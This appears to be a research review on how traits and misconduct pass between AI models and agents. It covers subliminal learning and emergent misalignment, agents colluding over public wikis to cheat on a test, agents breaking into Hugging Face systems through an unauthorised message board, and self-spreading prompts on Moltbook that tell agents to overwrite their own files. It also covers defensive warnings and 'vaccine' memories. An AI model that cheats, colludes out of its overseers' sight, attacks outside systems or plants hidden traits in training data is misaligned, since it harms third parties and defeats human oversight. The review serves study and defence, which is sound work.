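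A simplified version of the argument starts with the shared weights $\theta_0$ and a measure $L$ that is lower the more strongly a model shows the trait. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in the direction that lowers $L$ fastest:

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes a small step towards the teacher's output on some input $x$. Let the matrix $J$ record how much each output on $x$ changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta_T$, and gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

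$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves opposite to the teacher. Because the teacher moved straight down the slope of $L$, the student's $L$ cannot rise if the steps are small. The choice of $x$ affects only $J$.

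For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the trait is a high output on the input $(1, 0)$. Both models start with weights $(0, 0)$, and training changes the teacher's to $(1, 0)$. The student trains only on the input $(1, 1)$, where the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student's weights become $(0.1, 0.1)$, and its output on $(1, 0)$ rises to 0.1, although it was never trained on that input. Before this step, both models output 0 on the input $(0, 1)$, so training on that input instead would not have changed the student's weights.

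If the student had started from different weights, its own matrix would replace the first $J$ in $J^\top J$. The product would no longer be a square and could be negative. The gap between the two outputs would also include every other difference between the models.

### How far real training departs from the theorem

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands, usually with a modified form of gradient descent. It also does not establish how large the effect is or rule out an effect of zero.

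Read literally, the theorem does not cover the owl experiment. A teacher instructed to love owls has exactly the same weights as the student, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. The theorem could apply only if the instructions act like a change in the weights. Filtering also departs from the theorem's assumptions, because a student trained on selected outputs is no longer matching the teacher's full behaviour.

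Researchers have tested what happens over many steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues introduced this set-up, in which the network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it also learns to recognise digits.

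Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times. Students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The average overlap with that direction was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The whole effect therefore came from a very small overlap acting over many steps.

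Students pick up a teacher's traits less reliably when training has moved the teacher far from their shared starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students learned more as training changed the teacher's weights more, but learned less once the change became too large. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, and had students copy only the teachers' outputs on digits. One small network passed on about 41% of the flaw, but two networks designed for images passed on almost none. This suggests that, besides a shared start, the trait must affect the outputs that the student copies.

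Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. In their analysis, having few extra outputs limits how much can pass to the student, and random noise works better than real images because it exercises more of the network.

### How numbers can carry a preference

A language model has no extra outputs, so the signal must be in the numbers. According to Hadley and Gultepe (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026), Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, such as 087. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect did not need such word-number pairs. They traced most of it to *divergence tokens*, the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026)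 reports that hiding these tokens from the student mostly removes the effect.

To explain how the signal produces a love of owls, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love an animal acts mainly like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the network's internal activity. The vector makes the model favour the animal and also shifts its choice of digits in arbitrary ways specific to that network. A student that learns to reproduce the digits acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference.

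Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both models. When they removed the vector from a teacher that still had its instructions, students trained on its numbers acquired almost no preference. When they replaced the student's activity along its learned vector with the original model's, the student lost more than half of its acquired preference. As the account predicts, the preferences that students acquired across 16 animals were largely those that the vector could produce when added directly. The vector did not produce a preference for four of the animals, and no student acquired a preference for them.

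A different network responds to a different vector, which would explain why the numbers usually don't influence other models. If this account is right, the theorem could also apply to teachers with instructions, because adding a fixed vector is much like changing some of the weights.

Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with this. They found that students imitated a steering vector when they had added one to the teacher, but not when they had given the teacher instructions instead. Some of the disagreement may come from how they built the vector. They used the model's response to "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

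Their other main result supports the idea that the link between preference and digits is arbitrary. They added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before the experiment. If the link depended on meaning, such as the saying that cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

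### Whether the effect is an artefact of cheap training

Most experiments on open models used *LoRA*, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ sets how many numbers LoRA can adjust, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

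Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from this restriction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 examples at different ranks. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
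| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

The effect rose and then fell as rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no effect under full fine-tuning in three models.

The preference also depended on the student's instructions. During training, a standard instruction began by telling the students they were Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, the rank-32 student named wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 12.9% when it had no instruction. For several animals, applying the trained weight changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. A student can therefore carry a trait in its weights that shows much less when the training instruction is missing.

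*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the first part of this argument. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, for every rank, but lower ranks need larger steps with their version of LoRA. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, low ranks passed on the preference with 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with so little data. Every rank tested succeeded with 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning came close as the number grew to a million.

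Repeating data did not have the same effect. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 examples worked less well than two passes through 25,800. This fits the divergence-token explanation, since new sequences add places where the teacher's trait makes a difference.

The reply refutes the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA, but it does not challenge the finding about instructions. Other results confirm that the effect is fragile. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students named the target animal in almost all their answers, while Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in the same model. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as much data and tuned their training settings. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher's instructions led to meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

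A large developer could easily do full fine-tuning on a million examples. But those examples all came from one teacher with one trait, and a developer who mixes data from many sources might see a weaker effect. Tests could also miss a trait. In one run with full fine-tuning, the probability that the student assigned to "cat" rose from the start, but the student almost never gave that answer for about 1,000 steps.

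### Passing traits to a different model

Training data with some meaning can pass traits to models that do not share the teacher's base model. In *Subliminal learning across models*, researchers had Gemma 3 12B write short answers to ordinary questions while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that mentioned or hinted at the subject, first with about a hundred search patterns and then with another language model. Qwen, OLMo and Gemma students trained on the remaining answers all became more likely to name the subject as their favourite. Training on neutral answers had no such effect.

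The researchers acknowledge that this is not strictly subliminal. For example, the answers written with a love of New York kept recommending public transport. Some students also came to prefer something related to the intended target over the target itself, such as Lenin over Stalin or Eastern Orthodoxy over Catholicism. This suggests that they picked up on real associations between ideas, which other models share. A filter could in principle detect such associations, while the patterns in the number sequences may be detectable only by the network that produced them.

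A teacher can even pass on a trait without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects from existing pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ to a prompt $x$. It scores each pair by how much an instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, strengthens a model's preference for $y^+$:

$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x,s)}{p(y^-\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}.$$

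Training on the highest-scoring pairs gives a student the trait, even if the student has a different base model. The text itself is unchanged, so the trait passes through the selection of pairs. Moving to a new base model may therefore protect a developer from hidden signals in number sequences, but not from a biased selection of ordinary text. Checking where data came from is a separate defence.

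### From narrow misconduct to broad misalignment

Training data can also contain open misconduct, as when a developer trains a model on code from agents that cheated. The model may then learn to misbehave in other ways too. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned on unrelated tasks, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Nief and colleagues cite later work that found it across several model families, sizes and training methods.

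One possible reason is that a model represents different kinds of misconduct in overlapping ways. Blank and colleagues cite research linking emergent misalignment to a single direction in a model's internal activity. If moving along that direction makes insecure code more likely, training on such code will push the model that way, and other bad behaviour will become more likely too. The model could learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour, but nothing in the training data favours that narrower change.

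*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides newer evidence of such overlap. The study measured whether a teacher model with one trait also strengthened other traits in its student. Related traits tended to rise together in clusters, and the effects became more specific later in training. The traits tested included preferences among 30 colours, so the results support the general idea of overlap more than any claim about misconduct.

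Subliminal learning can follow emergent misalignment, as it did in the maths experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Removing every insecure program from the student's data would not have protected the student.

### Thought Virus

Unrelated tokens can also bias agents without any training. In *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026), six agents running on Qwen2.5-7B passed messages down a chain. The researchers first tried all thousand three-digit numbers and found that telling the model to love some of them, such as 613, made it more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. They told the first agent to love one of these numbers and to spread that love, then asked every agent for its favourite animal with the messages still in its context. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal.

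After conversations about the most effective number, the first agent named the lion about 1,386 times as often as an agent without instructions, and the sixth about nine times as often. These multiples are large because the agent without instructions rarely named the lion. Its rate was at most 0.07%, since the first agent's rate could not exceed 100%, so the sixth agent named the lion in fewer than 0.7% of its answers.

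Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so these conversations make a better comparison. Averaged over the ten numbers chosen for the lion, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as after random numbers, and the sixth named it twice as often. Of ten animals, the bias was statistically significant for six at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth.

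Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made agents less truthful. The third agent in a shorter chain answered 73.8% of questions about common misconceptions correctly after conversations about "deceitful" numbers, compared with 74.2% after "truthful" ones. An agent with neutral instructions and no conversation scored 78.7%, so talking about either kind of number lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did.

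This spread resembles subliminal learning because the messages never name the animal and the link between number and animal is specific to a model. But the models' weights don't change, and the agents openly pass on a fondness for the number. Each agent that receives the message then develops the bias toward the animal from the number in its context.

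## Records of deployed agents

Researchers chose the numbers that biased those chains of agents and planted most of the first cheats in the coding experiments. Records of agents at work can show what happens when researchers don't introduce the bias or the cheating. The most detailed record comes from May and June 2026, when agents taking a timed test for OpenAI used small public wikis to help one another pass, although nobody had asked them to cooperate.

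### The wiki episode

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had to look up figures on public statistics websites. It usually got five questions in a row, with plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others, which were variations on the first. Many agents took the same test at about the same time but were not all on the same question, so an agent on the fourth question could write down the earlier questions and its answers for an agent still on the second.

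OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on 4 September 2026, traces how the notes developed. The agents first managed to edit a dormant German wiki on 24 May, and began by posting lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, as agents started to address one another and trade answers. It stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only briefly in July. The researchers identified the agents as OpenAI's largely from what the agents wrote about themselves.

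They also released the agents' edits, which De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* to work out how much of what an agent did was copied from what it could see. Excluding human accounts, the release has 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. The analysis covers the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test question, and leaves out agents that only posted links. Usernames don't match agents exactly, because some agents renamed themselves and a few shared a generic name.

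Half of the usernames were active for two hours or less, and the agents remembered nothing after the test, so anything one batch of agents passed to the next had to go through the wiki's pages. For each edit, the record contains the new text, the previous version of the page, and the list of recent edits across the wiki. This makes the record unusually good evidence, but it is incomplete. A few deleted pages are lost, and Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had found similar activity on twelve more websites, some of it before and after the period they first described.

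### Where to write

The wiki had no index, so a new agent could create a page or pick one from the list of recent edits. About a third created a new page with their first edit about the test. When agents added to a page they had not used before, that page appeared in the last 100 edits in 89% of cases.

Agents were more likely to choose a page the more of those 100 edits it accounted for. The slope of this relationship was 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality, so about a fifth of the agents chose a page with a fifth of the recent edits. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single recent edit. The number of past writers mattered much less, and having more than a few made almost no difference among pages with similar numbers of recent edits.

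De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on its page. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% in the record. A few pages became crowded because each edit returned its page to the top of the list of recent edits.

They conclude that agents were picking whatever lines they could see without evaluating the pages, but the data don't establish this. If 60 agents are working on one task, 30 on a second and 10 on a third, and each writes only on the page about its own task, the three pages will hold about 60%, 30% and 10% of the recent edits. New agents from the same batches will choose the pages in those proportions, so the slope would be 1 even if no agent copied another. The analysis can't rule out this explanation because it counts every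 recently edited page about a test question as a possible choice, whatever the agent's own task. Comparing several pages about the same task would be a better test.

### What name to use

The wiki prompted every editor for a username, and the agents built theirs from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. The last 30 names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the 30 before them (coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19 in a joint fit). Names on the page where the newcomer first wrote predicted the choice better than recent names across the wiki (0.64 and 0.37).

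To explain this pattern, De Marzo and colleagues simulated neutral copying with a small rate of invention. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, inventing each piece with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise copying one at random from the last 30 names. With $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record. The most common piece appeared in 477 simulated names, compared with 432 in the record.

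Those two matches are weak evidence, because the researchers chose $\varepsilon$ to produce them. The first is almost automatic, since 7% of the 3,603 pieces in the simulation is 252. The same setting also reproduced how many pieces were rare, fairly common or very common, which is more impressive.

The model also implies that every name goes out of fashion. A piece stays in view for the next 30 newcomers, who choose 90 pieces between them, and each choice copies it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/90$. The average number of copies is therefore

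$$R = 90\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{90} = 1-\varepsilon = 0.93.$$

This is just below the contagion threshold of 1, so a piece eventually disappears, after an average of $1/\varepsilon$, or about 14, uses. In the record, each piece was used about 16 times. The popular pieces changed from day to day. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, and "Scout" and "OECD" were common on 20 June.

According to De Marzo and colleagues, the popular names differed from the others only in having been used first. That is doubtful for "OECD", because some test questions came from OECD statistics, so agents could have taken the name from their task. An OpenAI model might also come up with "Open", "AI" and "Agent" on its own. The brief popularity of "Scout" and "Watcher" is harder to explain without copying.

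### How to phrase a note

The analysis of wording covers 17 conventions, each with two competing forms. Agents could write "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test, for example, or "1,234" or "1234" for a number. Let $\rho$ be the share of form A among the uses already on the page. The chance that an agent writes A is then

$$P(A\mid\rho) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho,$$

where $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. These two "floors" measure how often agents follow their own habit instead of the page. They added up to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki, such as "R4", and 0.28 for habits of typing, such as capitals and number formats.

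Agents followed the page more than the rest of the wiki. In 348 cases, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in the last 30 uses by other agents, and agents chose the page's form in 72% of them. As a result, each page tended to be internally consistent but different from its neighbours.

This is the best evidence of copying in the record. If the agents had merely shared a habit from training, they would have written "R4" equally often whatever the page showed, and the slope would have been near zero. The slope was 0.94 for coined terms, 0.79 for near-synonyms and 0.86 for typing habits. Agents on one page often had the same task, so they may have taken a number format from the question rather than from each other, but that explanation is less likely for a term that agents coined on the wiki.

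De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer such a population without any access to the models. Their formula shows how long that influence lasts. A page's share of A stops changing, on average, when $P = \rho$, which happens at

$$\rho^* = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A+\mu_B}.$$

The agents' habits eventually determine the share $\rho$, as the prior determines the outcome in a chain of learners. This happens slowly because the page's earliest uses stay in view. After $n$ uses, one more changes the share by $(P-\rho)/(n+1)$ on average, so the expected distance from $\rho^*$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-(\mu_A+\mu_B)}$. When a page grows tenfold, 81% of the initial distance remains for a typical coined term, compared with 52% for a typing habit. New procedures and labels are therefore the easiest things to plant. The analysis doesn't address whether agents would accept a false answer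 as readily as a new label.

### Where the decision to cheat came from

The harmful choice was using the wiki to cheat, not writing "R4" instead of "#4". The copying models assume that agents had already chosen to cheat, because the models include an agent only if it wrote on a page about a test question. Agents that read such a page and declined to take part left no edits, and neither did agents that never looked at one. The wiki also did not log which pages agents read. Without data on those agents, nobody can compare how often agents cheated with and without an example, as Vaid did with planted team files.

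The wiki's moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, which accidentally created something close to an experiment. Some agents may have found the notes for their task missing for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. If those agents cheated less, the notes probably contributed to the cheating. The test would be weak because only 292 of 4,024 pages were missing when the agents stopped. It would also require OpenAI's own logs of what the agents did when they wrote nothing.

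The agents had several reasons to cheat that did not depend on seeing others do it. They all had to answer within very short time limits, and stored answers helped them do so. Training could also have given them all a tendency to cheat. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, asks how the agents all found the same obscure wiki and raises the possibility that reinforcement learning played a part. If agents that used the wiki scored better and OpenAI trained on those scores, later agents could have gone there because training had taught them to, without copying anyone. But collusion.wiki could not establish whether the task was part of training or only a test.

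OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It describes a different group of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common over the course of a training run for the main model involved. It believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If the wiki agents had similar training, many of them may have been ready to exchange notes before they saw one. The notes could still have led other agents to join in, and they clearly made cheating easier.

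### Identical models, identical choices

Agents may behave alike without copying one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases, including an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Copying is unlikely because they had little time to see one another's choices, but it is possible because agents in these game experiments had a shared forum.

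A writing workshop gives cleaner evidence because agents in separate runs could not have seen one another's work. Given no guidance on subject matter, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, a group of agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own source code.

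Agents can misbehave in unison for the same reason. In repeated prisoner's dilemma games, agents all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Copying and a shared model can also both contribute to the same behaviour. In a pricing game, between three and eight sellers were each told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny, using a public list of everyone's prices. The sellers could copy one another, but they also had the same model, costs and goal. Hiding the list from some sellers would help to separate the effect of copying from the effect of these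 similarities.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. The wiki agents were closer to the laboratory case, since many of them had the same task at about the same time in the same kind of sandbox. They could easily have found the same shortcut independently.

Other experiments in the study tested how agents use information from their peers. In one, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. This suggests that a false note could mislead some models much more than others.

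In a second test, groups of four agents had to combine their facts to find the better of two options. The facts known to all four favored the worse option, and each agent also held some of the evidence for the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, while groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. In most groups, then, discussion did not change the initial view.

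Contact between agents can also make behaviour worse. In a third experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, which was retaliation more than imitation. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

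### Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook, a social network used by AI agents, for self-spreading ideas like those they had created in the laboratory. They started with 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026 and removed a spam campaign for a crypto token, which left about 700,000. A keyword search for phrases such as "repost this" or "modify your soul" reduced these to about 35,000. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify which posts really tried to make other agents spread something, leaving about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors.

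The researchers next looked for other posts that shared links, distinctive names or stretches of text with these, or had a similar meaning. One or a few accounts had written most or all of the posts in each of several groups that at first looked like successful outbreaks. The most prominent group contained a request for agents to post in a particular forum, save the request in memory and append it to everything they wrote later. Seven accounts promoted it, posting at such regular intervals that one person was probably running them all. Some other agents complied but stopped soon after the seven did, and the request had travelled one hop at most.

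A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter began posting less. It was also popular with people on the wider internet, so human owners may have told their agents about it. Fewer than ten posts from other agents repeated its installation instructions, which were meant to overwrite an agent's files with the new faith.

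This is fairly good evidence that no message with explicit instructions to repeat it spread widely on Moltbook in that period. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence, because the keyword search would miss ideas that spread without such instructions. Agents also had less reason to spread messages on Moltbook than on the wiki. A wiki note with test answers helped the agent that read it, and agents on the same task had a reason to add to it, while an agent on Moltbook gained little by repeating someone else's slogan.

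*MoltNet* (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 Moltbook agents. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes, and their later posts moved further from the persona they had declared. This is drift within individual agents, although other agents' approval may have caused it. Agents also objected when others broke a community's norms.

Hostile posts early in a thread were followed by more conflict in the replies. This could be contagion, or a divisive topic could have made both the early posts and the replies hostile. Agents rarely escalated a dispute and usually stopped replying. To better identify the causes, *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends checking such estimates by hand and running simulations that vary the agents' models, instructions and memory.

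### Notes that carry aims forward

Agents on the wiki mostly left answers, but those in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also left requests, assignments and plans. OpenAI had intended them to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they set up an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another, reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and the unauthorised communication itself. In one case, an agent paused because it thought a step was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

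Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its height quickly joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

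The 90% figure overstates how persuasive the messages were, because it leaves out agents that never used the board. Most of the agents that did use it also had the same motive to cheat before they read any messages, because they were working on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 of these unsolved ones, and according to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

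Wijk and colleagues describe some agents that then ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task, to get information for the others. Self-interest explains this less well, since the agents were giving up their own chance of a reward, so it is better evidence that an aim passed from one agent to another. But the recruiters often picked agents with little of their budget left, or told them they had nothing to lose. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

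An earlier interruption suggests the notes were not the only cause. In early July, OpenAI's engineers erased a previous message board's messages when they rebuilt its server. By 8 July, agents stuck on difficult tasks had created a new board. They probably had no old notes to copy, so their willingness to communicate must have come largely from their training and their situation. The notes then influenced what they did together.

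The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case from the same month, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The Record adds that an agent wrote rules for its fellow agents, including a request to share any solutions. All of these agents already had the same task, so the notes passed on resources and ways of working together more than a new aim. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are a poor guide to how often agents use what earlier agents leave behind.

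## Making individual agents harder to sway

When OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to recruit one another, some read the messages and refused to take part. Researchers have tried to make such refusals more common by changing the agents themselves. The simplest change is to add a few sentences to an agent's instructions.

### A warning in the standing instructions

In their experiments on self-spreading ideas, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a warning to the end of some agents' system prompts (their standing instructions). They told these agents that a fair number of others had caught "mind viruses" and asked them to help stop the spread. They also gave them a simple rule, which was to refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent. The researchers did not refine the warning after first writing it.

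The warning completely stopped the four ideas that called for an action, such as deleting a user's files. But those ideas had evolved among agents without a warning, so the researchers ran the search again with the warning in place. The language model that revised the texts could read whole conversations, including the refusals. It produced more than 150 texts over 15 generations, and none spread further than one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first agent. In rare cases an agent carried out the action but would not pass the idea on.

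All of these later tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not carry over to other models. The search was also narrow, because the language model mostly wrote texts that openly asked agents to spread them, which the rule forbids. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that successful ideas need such requests, because agents soon stop passing on ideas that lack them. They accept that a subtler idea might get past the warning, as might a jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its instructions.

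The best text from the second search suggests how an attack could adapt. It described a cryptocurrency slogan as a test string for checking that files had survived a memory wipe, and it recommended telling other agents about this handy workaround. It spread to a new agent in about 5% of attempts. Even if that rate held each time an agent passed the idea on, each carrier would need more than 20 contacts for the idea to keep spreading, but agents on a busy network could have that many.

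Copied cheating is harder to prevent because it looks like ordinary work. The cheats that Vaid planted came with no request to adopt them or pass them on, so an agent following the rule would have nothing to refuse. Persuasion also played little part, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater endorsed its cheat in the team chat and 54 of 84 cheated when it did not. Neither study tested the warning against copied cheats, but an explicit rule against cheating did little to stop Vaid's agents.

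The researchers did not measure how much the warning hinders ordinary work. Agents often have good reason to do something and ask the next agent to do the same, for example when they hand over a safety checklist, and the rule, read literally, forbids this. After a warned partner talked one infected agent out of the idea, the agent wrote "Prefer skepticism over efficiency" into its own instructions. A team whose agents all followed that principle could be slow.

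### Reminding an agent of its traits

A model tends to attend less to its system prompt as a conversation grows longer. In the social dilemma games of Chang and colleagues, repeating the prompt to counter this usually made players more antisocial. The prompt did not mention the agreeable and cooperative traits that the models had shown before the game, so repeating it strengthened only their competitive side.

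Their alternative is to write those unstated traits down. The model answers a questionnaire before the game, and any trait on which at least 85% of its answers match becomes a core trait. During the game, the system repeats the prompt and adds a randomly chosen statement that fits a core trait, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." The model's weights don't change, so this also works for models that a company can use only through an interface.

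The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in four antisocial traits when the player shared a game with one benevolent and one malicious player. The last two columns cover only the prisoner's dilemma, while the others also cover two other games.

| Model | No reminder | Prompt, every turn | Prompt and traits, every turn | Prompt and traits, 75% of turns | Prompt and traits, 25% of turns |
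|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 | +26.5 | +37.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 | +7.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.5 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 | −11.0 | −4.0 |

Reminders at every turn removed most of the antisocial shift in Llama and all of it in DeepSeek. With reminders at only a quarter of turns, both models became about as antisocial as with no reminder, though repeating the competitive prompt without the traits at that rate made them even more antisocial (+47.8 and +36.0). Chang and colleagues always combined the traits with the competitive prompt, so the traits might work better alone.

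These figures come from questionnaires, and the reminders use statements from the same collection as the questions, so a model that has just read that it values kindness may give kinder answers without playing any differently. Win rates give a little evidence about how the models play. Compared with repeating the prompt alone, adding traits raised the player's win rate slightly in three models but lowered it from 41% to 20% in gpt-oss-120b.

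The method also preserves whatever traits an agent starts with. Llama scored as risk-seeking before 95% of the games, so its reminders could include statements in favour of taking risks. A statement about kindness also gives a coding agent little reason to leave a faulty test failing, so the reminder would have to be about honesty in that case.

### False memories of a refusal

An operator can give an agent an example in which it has already behaved as it should, instead of describing how it should behave. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues called this "vaccination" in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) and tested it in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Shortly after the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix explosive chemicals. That agent did not control the robot, so the attack usually had to pass through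 other agents, which rewrote the instructions in their own words.

A vaccine gave the agent an invented first memory of a different malicious request, such as an urgent order to send the laboratory's microscopes to an unknown address. In the passive version, the agent remembered refusing, and in the active version, it also remembered warning its colleagues. The researchers compared these with two written instructions, one to watch for attacks and one to alert other agents as well.

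To measure cooperation, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five models.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to watch for attacks | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to watch and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
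| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

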